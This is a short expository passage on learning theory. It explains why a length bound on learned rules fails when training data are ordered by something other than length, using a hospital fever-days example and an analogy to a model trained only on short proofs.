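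A bound for length also applies only to data ordered by length. If the hospital instead orders its records by the number of fever days, and trains on stays of any length with up to seven such days, the rules "4, 8, 12, …" and "4, 9, 14, …" agree on all the training data, even with millions of records and some stays that last a year. The bound of eight symbols doesn't help, because the training data lack the one string of eight symbols that separates the rules. Similarly, a model that has mastered short proofs of every kind may still have seen no proof that uses the technique the harder theorems need.
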